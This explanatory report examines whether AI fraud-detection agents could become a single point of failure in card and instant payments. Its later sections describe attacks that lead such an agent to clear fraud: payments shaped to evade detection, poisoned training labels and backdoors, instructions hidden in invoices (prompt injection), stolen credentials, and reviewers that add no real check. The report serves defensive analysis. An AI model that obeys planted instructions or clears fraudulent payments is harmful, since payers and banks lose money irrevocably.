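# Fraud-detection agents as a single point of failure in AI-driven payment processing

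## How is a payment approved, and what do AI agents do in it?

Payment fraud detection means checking payments for signs that the person ordering one has no right to the money, or that a criminal has tricked the payer into sending it. Banks and card networks have long automated most of this work with statistical models that score each payment. In 2026 several banks also began using AI agents for it. In these systems, a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, looks up records, reaches a written conclusion and can act on it. Other AI agents, called payment agents here, have begun to order payments for customers and businesses. If a payment agent relies on a fraud-detection agent to judge whether a payment may proceed, the fraud-detection agent may become a single point of failure, meaning a component whose failure alone is enough to cause the harm.

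How much harm a fraud-detection agent's failure causes depends on the rest of the payment process, especially on who else can refuse the payment and whether anyone can get the money back. Card purchases and instant bank transfers differ sharply in both respects.

### A card purchase

Cards made up 61% of UK payments in 2023, according to the Payment Systems Regulator's *Market review of card scheme and processing fees* (2025). An ordinary card purchase involves five main parties. The cardholder pays with a card from the issuer, which is the cardholder's bank. The merchant takes the payment through an acquirer, a bank or other firm that handles its card payments. The network operator, usually Visa or Mastercard, sits between the issuer and the acquirer and writes the rules. A processor, which may be part of the operator's group or an outside company, also carries messages between the issuer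 and the acquirer.

When a customer buys a £60 coat in a shop, the terminal reads the card and sends the details to the acquirer, which forwards them through the network to the issuer. The issuer checks, among other things, that the account holds enough money and that nobody has reported the card lost or stolen, then sends its answer back along the same route. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Market review into the supply of card-acquiring services* (2021) describes this sequence, which is the same online except that software called a payment gateway replaces the terminal. The customer may also have to enter a PIN or pass an online identity check.

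The issuer's refusal matters most, but a merchant can also reject a payment before the issuer sees it. Visa's *Helping to maximize merchant success through authorization and fraud prevention* (2025) recommends that merchants check payments at this stage. The acquirer and the operator exercise most of their power earlier, by deciding which merchants and banks may use the network. The card and terminal decide a few payments offline, without contacting the issuer.

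Barking Iguana's *How Payments Work*, an engineer's blog and so only a rough guide, puts the issuer's decision at under 100 milliseconds and the whole exchange at about a second and a half. At that point the merchant has only been promised the money. The acquirer submits the day's transactions in batches. The banks then exchange records to work out who owes what (clearing) and pay one another (settlement), and the merchant typically receives its funds one to several days after the sale. Even then the cardholder can dispute the payment with the issuer, for instance because the goods never came, and the issuer can reclaim the money through a chargeback. If the merchant is insolvent, the network's rules make the acquirer liable.

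People therefore have some time to notice a wrong approval at the till and a way to reverse the payment. The coat may be gone, though, and somebody still bears the loss.

### An instant bank transfer

An instant transfer has neither the delay nor the dispute procedure. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/886 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) describes how one works and obliges banks in the euro area to offer instant transfers in euro. The parties are the payer, the payer's bank, the payee's bank and the payee, with a clearing and settlement system connecting the two banks.

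The first safeguard comes before the payer authorises the payment. The payer enters a name and an account number, and the payer's bank asks the payee's bank whether they match. If they do not, the payer's bank must warn the payer, who may still go ahead. Businesses that submit payments in bulk can opt out of this check, so it may not cover payments made by software that processes invoices in batches.

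When the payer's bank receives the order, it must immediately check that the conditions for the payment are met and that the payer has enough money, reserve the amount and send the payment on. The payee's bank must credit the payee and confirm that it has done so within ten seconds of the payer's bank receiving the order. If no confirmation arrives in time, the payer's bank restores the payer's account. The industry's rulebook, the European Payments Council's *SEPA Instant Credit Transfer*, is slightly stricter and allows nine seconds in total for the two banks and the system between them. Payment Expert (2026) reports internal deadlines at five, seven and nine seconds. The service runs day and night, and the scheme no longer caps the amount, although banks can set their own limits and customers can ask for one.

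The payer's bank can refuse an instant payment only before sending it. The payee's bank can then accept or reject it. The European Payments Council's *SEPA Instant Payments* describes an earlier version of the rulebook, under which the payer's bank could not unilaterally reject the transfer while waiting for that answer. Once the payee has the money, the payment is irrevocable, and the payer's bank cannot take it back. ACI Worldwide, which sells payment software, lists irrevocability among the benefits of instant payments. It gives merchants certainty but makes fraud harder to undo, which is why the European Union regulation requires banks to have robust fraud detection.

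The United States has a similar arrangement in FedNow, the central bank's instant payment service. The Federal Reserve's *Asked and answered* explains that most FedNow payments settle within a few seconds, and a timeout stops any that would take longer than 20 seconds. The recipient can use the money at once. Under the Federal Reserve's *FedNow Service Operating Procedures* (2026), a bank can send a message requesting the return of a payment, but the request does not compel its return.

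Ten seconds is too short for a person to investigate a payment, and European lawmakers have already had to move one check out of the transfer for this reason. Banks used to compare the parties to every transfer with sanctions lists, which produced a great many matches, most of them false. Staff could not investigate a match in time, so banks rejected the payments. The regulation now requires banks to screen their own customers against the EU's asset-freeze lists at least once a day, and forbids them to repeat that screening during the transfer. Fraud checks face the same time limit, but daily customer screening cannot replace them, because an honest customer can make a fraudulent payment, or appear to. A fraud check that needs more than a few seconds has to either finish before the payer's bank receives the order or wait until the money has gone.

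### The score and the threshold

A calculation does fit into the time available. Visa said in 2019 that its neural network, a statistical model that learns patterns from past examples, examines more than 500 attributes of a card payment in about a millisecond. Visa (2024) adds that the model draws on two years of the account's history. According to PaymentsJournal, it considers the amount, the time of day and whether the account has been active at that shop before. The model produces a score from 1 (least risky) to 99, and Visa passes it to the issuer, which decides what to do with it.

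The bank usually decides by comparing the score *s* with a threshold *t*. It stops the payment if *s* ≥ *t* and lets it through otherwise. The bank can make two kinds of error this way. It can let through a fraudulent payment that scores below *t*, or stop a legitimate one that scores at or above *t*, which is called a false decline. The miss rate is the share of all fraudulent payments that the bank lets through.

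In an invented example, a bank handles a million payments, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. With the threshold at 90, it stops 600 frauds and 2,000 honest payments, so it misses 40% of the fraud. Lowering the threshold to 75 stops 800 frauds and 12,000 honest payments. This halves the miss rate to 20% but adds 10,000 false declines, or 50 for each additional fraud caught. Moving the threshold can only reduce one error by increasing the other. To reduce both, the bank needs more information or a model that better separates fraud from honest payments.

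Where the threshold ought to lie depends on what each error costs. Suppose the bank can translate a score into a probability *p* that the payment is fraudulent. Let *L* be the loss if it approves a fraud and *C* the cost of stopping an honest payment, counting the customer's annoyance. Approving costs *pL* on average and stopping costs (1 − *p*)*C*, so the bank should stop the payment when

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

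With *C* at £5 and *L* at £495, the bank should stop any payment with more than a 1% chance of being fraudulent. If a dispute procedure lets the bank recover four-fifths of the loss, *L* falls to £99 and the cut-off rises to nearly 5%. Irrevocable payments therefore need a lower cut-off, which causes more false declines, even though the systems that carry them are promoted for completing payments at once.

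Many banks add a middle band between approving and blocking. Payments or accounts that look suspicious, but not suspicious enough to block outright, generate an alert for an analyst to investigate. FIS, a supplier of banking software, cites an industry estimate that 90% to 95% of alerts in anti-money-laundering work are false. FIS uses the figure to support a product, but it is close to the result for the invented bank above, where 94% of the payments stopped at the lower threshold are honest. Banks first found a use for agents in these queues of mostly false alerts.

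### What an agent adds to a model

A scoring model takes a fixed set of inputs and returns a number. FICO's *How Fraud Defences Must Evolve to Protect Agentic Commerce* calls such models the backbone of fraud detection for three decades, and presents agents as a layer on top of them. An agent investigates an alert in steps. Like an analyst, it can fetch the customer's identity documents, account history, login and device records and earlier alerts, then fetch more if questions remain. It then records its findings and conclusions. Depending on its permissions, it may also close the case or pass it on for review. Feedzai's *What Agentic AI Actually Changes in Fraud Prevention* (2026) lists gathering evidence, sorting alerts, drafting reports and testing detection rules as tasks that agents can take over. Both companies sell these systems, but their accounts of how the work is divided agree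 with what banks have announced.

A bank has more control over a model that returns a score than over an agent that returns a verdict. When a model returns a score of 82, the bank knows its threshold and can change it, and it can use past payments to work out how many frauds each threshold would have missed. An agent that writes "consistent with the customer's normal activity, no further action" has weighed the evidence and applied a threshold in a single step, and nobody explicitly chose that threshold. The bank can still measure how often such verdicts are wrong, but it has no threshold setting to adjust.

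Agents are also slower, and most are currently too slow for the ten-second window. The fastest investigation that any bank in this report has announced takes up to 17 seconds.

### What banks let agents do

That figure belongs to Starling Bank in the UK, which has also gone furthest in letting AI agents make decisions. The Paypers' *Starling Bank deploys AI agent for AML alerts* (2026), a trade-press report, describes an agent that investigates alerts about possible money laundering, produces the audit trail and issues a decision. The possible outcomes of such an investigation are closing the alert, escalating it or reporting the customer's activity to the National Crime Agency. Starling has not disclosed how far people review the agent's decisions, so it is unclear whether the agent can close an alert without a person looking at it.

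FIS's investigation agent, by contrast, only makes recommendations, and no case closes until an analyst confirms it, as The Paypers reported in *FIS AML agent built with Anthropic reaches US banks* (2026). The agent runs on Anthropic's Claude models, and Amalgamated Bank in the US is now deploying it. The bank projects that the agent will cut the time for a first review of an alert by more than 90%. Paul Chang, who runs the payment networks business at Amazon's cloud division, likewise told PYMNTS that agents can prepare a case but that human analysts should keep authority over the decision.

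Some agents work on the detection system itself. Feedzai's Farol examines a bank's rules and recommends new thresholds, according to The Paypers' *Feedzai launches Farol AI agent for fraud*. Nyx, from the Italian firm Cleafy, writes detection rules and reorganises existing ones, and is live at three European banks that Cleafy does not name. The Paypers' *Cleafy launches Nyx fraud investigation platform* says that analysts oversee Nyx, but does not specify whether they approve each rule before it takes effect. An error in a rule affects every payment the rule applies to, not just the single case that an error in an alert would affect.

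When AI agents make payments, banks have mostly kept the customer's approval as the last step. Starling's assistant can prepare a payment from a spoken instruction, but the customer authorises it with a tap, according to The Paypers' *Starling Bank launches voice payments via AI assistant* (2026). Before an agent could book and pay for a coffee tasting with a Danske Bank card, the customer had to explicitly approve the purchase and confirm it with a passkey, a login credential stored on a device. The Paypers' *Mastercard, Danske Bank complete AI payment* calls this Denmark's first payment made entirely by an AI agent. Santander's agent bought a T-shirt over the bank's live payment systems, but LBC's *Santander and Mastercard complete live payment executed by AI agent* describes the purchase as part of a pilot in a controlled environment. Banker & Tradesman reported that Metro Credit Union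 in Massachusetts has a bot that lets customers move money and make loan payments, but did not specify what confirmation the customer gives.

Mastercard has tested a looser arrangement, in which a person approves a range of possible purchases in advance and the network enforces the limits when the agent pays. The Paypers' *Mastercard, Antom test AI agent payments* describes two examples. In a pilot in Singapore with the payments firm Antom, a business set spending limits and permitted purchases, and an agent then bought digital services within them. In a separate live purchase, an agent bought a cup of coffee using an instruction that the consumer had recorded beforehand, a form of signed mandate.

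Payments made by AI agents also make older fraud models less reliable. Many fraud systems look at typing rhythm, mouse movements and implausible speed, so a legitimate agent can look suspicious because it doesn't type and acts faster than a person could. Sheryl Shinn, chief information officer of Hometown Financial Group, told Banker & Tradesman that a system will block a transaction if it suspects a bot. Banks that want agents as customers will have to relax these checks or find other ways to detect fraud. One obvious option is a fraud-detection agent that can investigate the context of a payment.

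### Where the two jobs meet

Starling Bank already offers businesses one assistant that both helps them manage their transactions and flags the warning signs of scams, according to its press release *Starling launches agentic AI assistant for business* (2026). For personal customers, the same assistant includes a scam-checking agent. If a customer mentions sending £3,000 for a new partner's flight, the agent asks how the two met and why the partner cannot pay, and if the answers fit a known pattern it advises the customer to talk to the bank, according to The Paypers' *Starling Bank launches AI Scam Intelligence agent*. Starling also plans to train a single model on more than 15 billion of its transactions and use it from early 2027, first in fraud detection and later in the assistant, according to The Paypers' *Starling, NVIDIA build AI model on UK sovereign cloud* (2026).

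None of these institutions has announced a system in which one agent releases money based solely on another agent's judgment. At Starling, the customer must tap to approve before the money moves. But a payment system can be designed without that step, and the Singapore pilot did not require a tap for each purchase.

Without it, a payment agent with an invoice to pay submits the details to a fraud-detection agent. The fraud-detection agent investigates and returns a clearance, a statement that the payment may proceed (unrelated to clearing between banks). The payment agent then places the payment order with the bank. The ten seconds begin only when the bank receives that order, so an investigation of 17 seconds, or of several minutes, can finish before they start. If the bank treats the clearance as its fraud check, it only has to establish that the account holds enough money and that the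 payee's bank will accept the payment. After that, the payment is irrevocable.

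## When is a fraud-detection agent a single point of failure?

An agent is compromised when someone else has altered its inputs, instructions, model, credentials or messages so that its output serves them. A compromised fraud-detection agent could clear fraudulent payments. FINOS's risk catalogue for the finance industry covers this danger in one sentence of *Multi-Agent Trust Boundary Violations*, in which the compromised agent gives false clearances to payment agents and fraudulent payments go ahead "without proper scrutiny".

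The Fintech Open Source Foundation (FINOS) is the financial-services branch of the Linux Foundation, and its members include Moody's and NVIDIA. It released the first draft of its catalogue in October 2024 (FINOS, 2024) and added a set of risks specific to AI agents a year later (FINOS, 2025). The current version, the *AI Governance Framework* (FINOS, 2026), still contains the entry. FINOS also included it among several agent risks in its *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system.

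The entry is good evidence that people who work on bank technology consider this failure plausible enough to plan for, but not that it has happened or is likely. The sentence about payments is one of five short scenarios, and FINOS gives no incident, experiment or frequency for any of them. In the payments scenario, FINOS also assumes that nobody else properly examines the payment, which depends on how each bank arranges its checks.

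### A test

*AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to make this question precise. The paper aims to measure how much an AI agent can do alone in systems where people or other agents are supposed to approve its actions. It starts from an outcome, such as money reaching a client's account, and looks for every group of participants that can bring it about. A group is a minimal sufficient coalition if its members can produce the outcome together but could not if any one of them dropped out.

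In their example, a case handler at a bank wants to compensate a client. In bank A, the handler has no access to payments, so no coalition can pay the client. In bank B, the handler can pay directly and forms a coalition of one. In bank C, the handler can only request a payment and a payment reviewer can only approve it, so the smallest coalition is {handler, reviewer}. Banks B and C can make the same payment, but in bank C nobody can make it alone.

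Chen and colleagues count the participants who must take part. To apply their definition to fraud, a bank needs to know which participants a criminal must compromise. Suppose a fraud-detection agent clears payments and a payment agent then orders them. Both take part, so the arrangement resembles bank C. But a criminal needs to compromise only the fraud-detection agent, because the payment agent is meant to pay once a payment has been cleared.

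Bank C would have the same weakness if the reviewer approved every request. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they count each reviewer as a separate participant no matter how independent or diligent it is, and note that human approvers accept most permission requests from AI agents.

The adapted test assumes that a criminal can get a fraudulent payment submitted. The fraud-detection agent is a single point of failure if compromising it alone would release that payment while everything else works as designed, and the payment would not be released if no component were compromised.

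If the payment agent makes a payment whenever *D* clears it, {*D*} is in *K*. Suppose the bank adds an independent check, *I*, that does not rely on *D*'s clearance and is unlikely to fail for the same reason as *D*. If *I* would stop the payment, and the money cannot move without *I*'s approval, the criminal has to compromise both *D* and *I*, so the relevant set becomes {*D*, *I*}.

The bank has to apply the test to every route a payment can take. If *I* examines only payments above €1,000, *D* remains a single point of failure for the rest. If the bank lets payments through when *I* is offline, *D* is a single point of failure during those outages. Likewise, the smallest coalition that succeeds in any permitted state of the system determines the result of Chen and colleagues' measure.

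Real checks also miss some fraud. If *I* stops 60% of the frauds that reach it, compromising *D* alone still releases the other 40%. It is therefore more useful to identify the payments for which the agent is a single point of failure, and their total value, than to give one verdict on the whole system.

### Adding an agent without adding a check

How much a second fraud-detection agent helps depends on how the bank connects it. If both agents must clear every payment, a criminal may have to compromise both. If the bank adds the second agent to process payments faster, and either agent can clear a payment alone, the criminal can choose which one to compromise. Chen and colleagues call the first arrangement authority separation and the second authority replication.

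They measured both in three AI agents that write and run software: OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenCode. Across 13 settings, they worked out which participants were needed for each of 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the project or reading a file of credentials. For each outcome, a participant scores 1 if it can act alone, 1/2 if it needs one other participant, 1/3 if it needs two, and 0 if it cannot contribute to the outcome. A participant's overall score is the average of these scores.

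OpenCode shows replication clearly. Its main agent can bring about 537 of the outcomes alone, for a score of 0.896. It can also start four kinds of helper agent, and each of them can bring about the same 537 alone, including one whose job is only to explore code. Codex has a similar pattern. In the setting where it asks the user for approval, its main agent can bring about 318 outcomes alone and another 279 with the user, which gives

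(318 + 279/2) / 599 = 0.764.

Each additional assistant the main agent starts also scores 0.764. Adding assistants does not reduce what the main agent can do, and each assistant can do the same things.

Gemini CLI shows how a reviewer can limit what an agent can do alone. In its most permissive setting, the main agent can bring about 545 outcomes by itself. Switching on Google's optional AI reviewer cuts that number to 11 and lowers the agent's score from 0.916 to 0.468. Codex's main agent needs an automatic reviewer's approval for 279 outcomes, but the reviewer can also bring about 134 outcomes on its own. A bank would have a similar problem if its second fraud-detection agent could both review clearances and release payments.

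None of these tools is a payment system, and the scores measure what participants can do, not how often they do it or how well a reviewer judges. But the scores do show that the number of agents in a system is a poor guide to the number of checks. Even when two agents must both approve a payment, their errors may be correlated, meaning that they make mistakes on the same payments more often than they would by chance.

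### The size of a complete failure

A hypothetical payment firm handles 1,000,000 payments a day, of which 500 are fraudulent, averaging €400 each. Its fraud-detection agent normally stops 90% of the frauds, so 50 get through each day, worth €20,000. If the agent is compromised and clears every fraud, all 500 get through, worth €200,000 a day. The daily loss would grow once criminals noticed and sent more.

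On the example's normal day, the frauds that get through make up 0.005% of payments and average €400. Both figures lie between the real ones for card payments and credit transfers. According to the European Banking Authority and European Central Bank's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, fraud made up 0.015% of card payments in the European Economic Area in 2024, with an average value of €76, and 0.002% of credit transfers, with an average value of €2,155.

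The 90% is probably too high. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the trade body for UK banks, says the industry stopped 70p of every £1 of attempted unauthorised fraud in 2025. Unauthorised fraud means payments that the account holder did not approve, and the figure reflects all the banks' controls together.

When a fraud detector fails, the fraud that gets through increases by a larger factor if the detector was a good one. If it normally stops a share *c* of frauds, a complete failure multiplies the fraud that gets through by 1/(1 − *c*). This is about 3.3 for a detector that stops 70%, 10 for one that stops 90% and 100 for one that stops 99%. Because very little fraud gets past an excellent detector, a bank that has one may also wrongly conclude that it can do without some of its other checks.

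### Would other controls stop the payments?

The €200,000 loss assumes that nothing else stops any of the 500 frauds. That is a large assumption, because payments already pass through many controls. A control can make up for a false clearance only if it does not depend on that clearance, and it can prevent the loss only if it also acts before the money leaves. Some controls do not work against the many frauds that begin with a criminal tricking the customer into authorising the payment.

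| Control | Works despite a false clearance? | Acts before the money leaves? | Works if the customer has been tricked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authentication | Not if a low-risk verdict waives it | Yes | Rarely |
| Spending limit | Yes, if fixed in advance | Yes | Caps the amount |
| Payee name check | Yes | Yes | Only if the name is wrong |
| Card network's score | Only if the bank acts on it separately | Yes | Sometimes |
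| Receiving bank's checks | Yes | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Refund | Yes | No | Repays some victims |

European Union law requires strong customer authentication for many electronic payments, which means the payer has to prove their identity in two ways, such as with a password and a phone. For remote payments, the resulting code works only for one amount and one payee. If a fraud-detection agent wrongly cleared a payment, a criminal with stolen card details would still need to get past this step.

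This matters a great deal for cards, where criminals placed the order themselves in about 90% of fraud by value in 2024, according to the EBA and ECB. For credit transfers, however, 74% of fraud by value involved criminals manipulating the payer, who can then complete the authentication. EBA (2025) concluded that authentication remains effective against the frauds it was designed for, but that manipulation of payers needs other measures. If the 500 hypothetical frauds were transfers with the same mix, authentication that stopped every fraud except those involving manipulated payers would still let through €148,000 of the €200,000.

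Authentication can also depend on the fraud check. Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus maintains low payment fraud levels despite rising European risk* (2025), which covers the same European data, reports that firms widely waive authentication for remote card payments when transaction risk analysis rates the fraud risk as low. If the fraud-detection agent does that analysis, one wrong low-risk rating both clears the payment and removes the authentication that might have stopped it.

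**Spending limits.** A limit that the customer set in advance applies whatever the fraud-detection agent concludes. According to the European Parliament's *Payment services deal*, a deal on new EU payment rules will require banks and other payment firms to offer such limits. In *RegRally Insights* (2026), the advisory firm Ecovis expected the rules to apply from late 2027 or early 2028.

A limit reduces the size of a fraud but does not detect it. In the European data, the average fraudulent transfer is €2,155, less than half the overall average of €5,370. Large business payments raise the overall average, but a limit high enough for ordinary payments will often allow fraudulent ones too. Limits may work better against investment scams, which UK Finance says often start with small payments and grow, though the criminal may still persuade the customer to raise the limit.

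**Payee name checks.** The new EU rules will also make the payer's bank refuse a transfer if the payee's name and account number do not match, instead of only warning the payer. This check does not rely on the fraud-detection agent's clearance. It can catch a criminal who has replaced a builder's account number on an invoice with their own, but not a fake investment firm that gives its own name and account number. UK Finance counted £576 million lost to authorised fraud in the UK in 2025, including £437 million from scams in which the customer paid the intended payee but the payee was dishonest.

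Visa's own risk score for a card payment could reveal that the issuer's fraud-detection agent wrongly cleared a fraudulent payment, but only if the issuer has a separate rule for acting on the score. If the issuer just feeds the score to the agent and follows the agent's verdict, a compromised agent can ignore it.

The receiving bank is a stronger safeguard because it is a different firm and knows the history of the payee's account. It can flag an account that suddenly receives large sums from strangers, even if every payer sent the money willingly. It can already reject an instant transfer. According to PwC Legal, the new EU rules will require monitoring on both the payer's and the payee's side and will require the receiving firm to freeze payments it finds suspicious. Another firm's checks can work when the sender's have failed, as in August 2025, when German banks blocked PayPal's direct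 debits after a failure in PayPal's own fraud screening.

The receiving bank has only seconds to judge an instant transfer, and a new account has little history to examine. UK customers lost £576 million to authorised fraud in 2025, all through payments that neither the sending nor the receiving bank stopped in time.

Since October 2024, UK payment firms have had to reimburse eligible victims of authorised fraud, who were tricked into making a payment. The sending and receiving firms share the cost. According to UK Finance, victims recovered 88% of the losses covered by the scheme in its first year. These refunds do not depend on whether the fraud-detection agent cleared the payment, but they come after the criminal has the money.

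Reimbursement rules may prevent some later fraud by giving banks a stronger reason to stop it. Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by 73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026) reports that an independent evaluation found the UK's scam policies had reduced fraud losses in their first year. UK Finance nevertheless recorded a 19% rise in authorised fraud losses in 2025. Part of the difference may be timing, since UK Finance counts a scam when someone confirms it, sometimes years after the first payment. Even if the evaluation is right, refunding a customer after the agent wrongly clears a payment only moves the loss to the banks.

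The objection that existing controls provide a backup is therefore strongest for a purchase with stolen card details, if the fraud-detection agent cannot waive authentication. It is much weaker for an instant transfer made by a customer whom a criminal has tricked, or by a payment agent with standing permission to pay. If the amount is within the limit and the payee's name matches, the receiving bank may be the only barrier besides the fraud-detection agent. If the receiving bank accepts such a payment, the fraud-detection agent is a single point of failure.

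## How could a fraud-detection agent come to clear fraudulent payments?

A fraud-detection agent may clear a fraudulent payment because someone has tampered with the agent or because it lacks information it needs. An agent that is working properly may also clear one, since some frauds look just like honest payments. The payment agent receives the same clearance in every case. To recognise a compromised agent, a bank first has to know how much fraud the agent misses when nothing is wrong with it.

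### What a sound detector misses

In *Agentic Commerce Bench*, Srivastava and Paul (2026) measured this for AI agents that buy online services. They work at Gordon AI and tested their own open-source detector. They simulated the agents' purchases using real data on prices and failed payments, then inserted 20 kinds of fraud. In six of these, the seller is who it claims to be but cheats the buyer, for example by charging more than it quoted.

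A detector can catch more fraud simply by stopping more honest payments, so Srivastava and Paul limited false alarms. They chose thresholds at which the detector would send about 10% of honest sessions for review, where a session is a series of actions by one agent. It flagged 6.5% of new honest sessions. It flagged eight of the 20 kinds of fraud no more often than that, which is no better than chance.

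| What happens in the session | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| The claimed identity does not match the real one | 100% |
| The agent spends more than its limit | 90% |
| The agent splits a payment to stay under a limit | 53% |
| The agent obeys an instruction planted by an outsider | 38% |
| Nothing (honest session) | 6.5% |
| Someone substitutes a different payee | 6% |
| The seller overcharges | 3% |

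The detector missed nearly all the overcharging because honest purchases can also cost more than the quoted price. About 15% of them cost more than 1.15 times the quote, and the simulated cheats charged between 1.15 and 1.70 times the quote. Srivastava and Paul estimate that catching more of the cheats would mean refusing roughly a fifth of legitimate traffic. Overall, the detector caught 26% of the fraudulent sessions with a budget of 1%, and 69% with a budget of 20%.

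These rates are rough, and a bank should not expect the same ones. The table covers only about 30 sessions for each kind of fraud, so any rate in it could be off by 19 percentage points. The median payment in the underlying data is also less than one US cent, so a human review, which Srivastava and Paul price at $1, costs 143 times as much.

However, comparing misses by type of fraud is useful for payments of any size. This detector normally flags agents that overspend 90% of the time, so somebody should investigate if it began clearing them. Clearing an overcharge would be normal for it.

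### Payments shaped to look normal

Criminals can exploit a detector's limits by choosing payments that it is likely to clear, which researchers call evasion. They need a stolen card, control of an account or a customer they can trick, but no access to the bank's systems. The agent receives an accurate record of each payment, so it is not compromised. Evasion affects only the payments that criminals have shaped.

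In *Foe for Fraud*, a peer-reviewed conference paper, Fok, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested whether altered fraudulent payments could evade a fraud-detection model. They used data on 284,807 card payments that Europeans made over two days in 2013, 492 of which were fraudulent. The model initially caught 92% of the frauds in the test data. They then used full access to the model to alter the frauds it had caught, and its detection rate fell to 56%. Of 36 altered frauds, 34 also got past a second model of a different type, trained on the same data.

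A criminal would find this hard to repeat. Banks do not release their models, and most of the altered values were anonymised statistical summaries rather than details such as the amount. Fok and colleagues did not show that a real purchase could produce those values.

*FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) makes more realistic assumptions. Its simulated attacker knows in general terms how the detector works, but cannot see inside it or look up the card's history. It submits payments, observes which ones succeed and adjusts. The attacker was tested on simulated card payments, where it also knew nothing of the shop's history, and on real payments from 2013, where it controlled only a quarter of the details. The detectors were a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and a neural network.

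| Payments and detector | Fraud normally missed | Let through in first 300 attempts | Let through in first 4,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, random forest | 18% | 24% | 28% |
| Simulated, neural network | 19% | 80% | 97% |
| Real, random forest | 9% | 46% | 64% |
| Real, neural network | 10% | 88% | 96% |

The two detectors are almost equally good at catching ordinary fraud, but on the simulated payments one lets through 28% of the attacker's frauds and the other 97%. A bank that chooses a detector by its ordinary miss rate could therefore pick one that is much easier to evade. However, the 300-attempt figures are more relevant, because few criminals have enough cards for thousands of attempts, and Lunghi and colleagues point out that banks block cards and update their models.

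A fraudulent payment that evades detection looks legitimate until the victim complains. Failed attempts are easier to spot, especially if many cards are used for similar payments within a short time. *FraudBench* (2026) offers a common benchmark for comparing how well financial risk models withstand manipulation. Fok, Lunghi and their colleagues attacked scoring models in their experiments, not language-model agents. An agent that relies on such a model's score would inherit its weakness unless it found other evidence of fraud.

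### Corrupted training data

Banks retrain their fraud models on recent payments. If a fraudulent payment gets through and nobody reports it, the bank may record it as legitimate and train the next model on it. An attacker who causes this on purpose is poisoning the model.

The main study of this danger in banking is *Fraud Detection Under Siege*, a 2023 peer-reviewed journal paper by Paladini, Monti and colleagues. They added artificial frauds to about a million real transfers from an Italian bank. Their six detectors each caught more than 90% of ordinary fraud. The simulated attacker had malware on 30 customers' devices and could see their past payments. The attacker began with frauds that resembled those payments, then raised the amounts as the bank retrained its detector on the frauds it had accepted.

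With little or no knowledge of the detector, the attacker got 49% to 83% of its submitted frauds through, depending on the detector and how greedy the attacker was. The average amount it stole over about two months ranged from €41,995 to €388,342. The detectors eventually caught a fraud against 53% to 91% of the victims, after a median of about 3 to 16 days. With full knowledge of the detector, the attacker got every fraud through and stole up to €1,029,231.

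These figures combine evasion with poisoning, because each accepted fraud both stole money and corrupted the training data. They also depend on a capable attacker, who needs the malware and a set of real bank transfers to train a stand-in for the bank's detector. Paladini and colleagues acknowledge that banks do not share such data. The stand-in rejected about nine in ten of the attacker's candidate frauds before they reached the bank.

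Paladini and colleagues also tried to defend the detectors by training them in advance on artificial frauds of this type. This stopped some of the limited-knowledge attacks completely and reduced the losses from most others, but it increased false positives by 13% to 83%.

An attacker with access to the bank's records could instead change the labels that mark past payments as fraudulent or honest. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao et al., 2026), a survey of attacks on financial AI, reports that even random changes to the labels increase the losses from misclassified fraud. A fraud-detection agent could also corrupt the labels. If the bank records a payment as honest whenever its agent closes the alert, any fraud the agent wrongly clears will be labelled honest in the next model's training data.

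Wrong labels across the whole dataset weaken the detector for everyone, and the bank can discover this by testing the new model on old frauds. Targeted poisoning is harder to notice. The attack in Paladini and colleagues' study affected only the chosen victims, and Zeng and colleagues describe backdoors, which change a model's behavior only when a particular trigger is present. In either case, investigators can later find the corrupted records in the training data, but the model remains compromised until the bank retrains it without them.

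### Instructions hidden in text

Unlike a scoring model, an agent built on a language model reads invoices, payment references and customers' messages. In an attack called prompt injection, an attacker puts an instruction in one of these texts, and the agent may follow it as if it came from the bank. The attacker doesn't need access to the bank's systems and may be able to reach the agent just by sending an invoice to one of the bank's customers.

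AI agents differ widely in how well they resist attacks. In test results published by the AI safety company Gray Swan in December 2026, attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time (iAfrica, *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*). These were not tests of fraud detection, and a bank can add other protections around its agent. But a criminal can send many invoices, so even 2.3% is too high if the agent's clearance alone releases money.

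A hidden instruction normally affects only the case where it appears. It can affect other cases if the agent keeps it in memory, or if the attacker adds it to a document the agent consults for every case, such as a guide to assessing suppliers.

The text usually stays on file, so an investigator who suspects a particular payment can find it. Detecting it automatically is harder. Srivastava and Paul's detector flagged only 38% of the sessions in which a payment agent followed a planted instruction. They also tried garak, a widely used security scanner, set to look for jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to break its safety rules. Garak flagged none of these sessions, although it recognised a jailbreak included as a control.

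### Stolen credentials and altered messages

An attacker may be able to clear fraudulent payments without influencing the fraud-detection agent. The agent uses credentials, such as a secret key, to prove its identity to other software. Anyone who steals them can clear any payment in the agent's name until the bank revokes the credentials. The forged clearances would have no matching investigation in the agent's own log, so the bank could find them by checking all clearances against that log.

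Identity checks do little to catch an agent that an attacker has manipulated or taken over, because its credentials are genuine. In *Securing Agentic Commerce Through Behavior-Aware Fraud Detection and Cybersecurity*, Ogunsusi (2026), who works at American Express, tested a system that examines both the payment and the agent making it. The system detected 99.73% of cases in which an attacker impersonated an agent and every case in which an agent exceeded its authority, but only 72.27% of cases in which an attacker had manipulated or taken over a legitimate agent. The test used simulated data and covered only agents that make payments, but a compromised fraud-detection agent is likely to be hard to detect too, since it normally clears payments.

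An attacker who can alter messages between the agents could turn a refusal into a clearance, or use a genuine clearance for a different payment. For example, the fraud-detection agent might correctly clear a £2,000 payment to a builder, and the attacker might then replace the builder's account number. Srivastava and Paul note that such a substitution may never reach the paying agent's reasoning, and their detector flagged only 6% of cases.

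The ACP protocol for purchases by AI agents contains a partial remedy. Its payment tokens expire, and each is restricted to a particular amount, currency, merchant and checkout session, according to *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026). If a clearance is only the word "approved", it is not tied to the payment the agent examined. The two agents' records would disagree after an attack of this kind, but to stop the payment, somebody would have to compare them before the money left.

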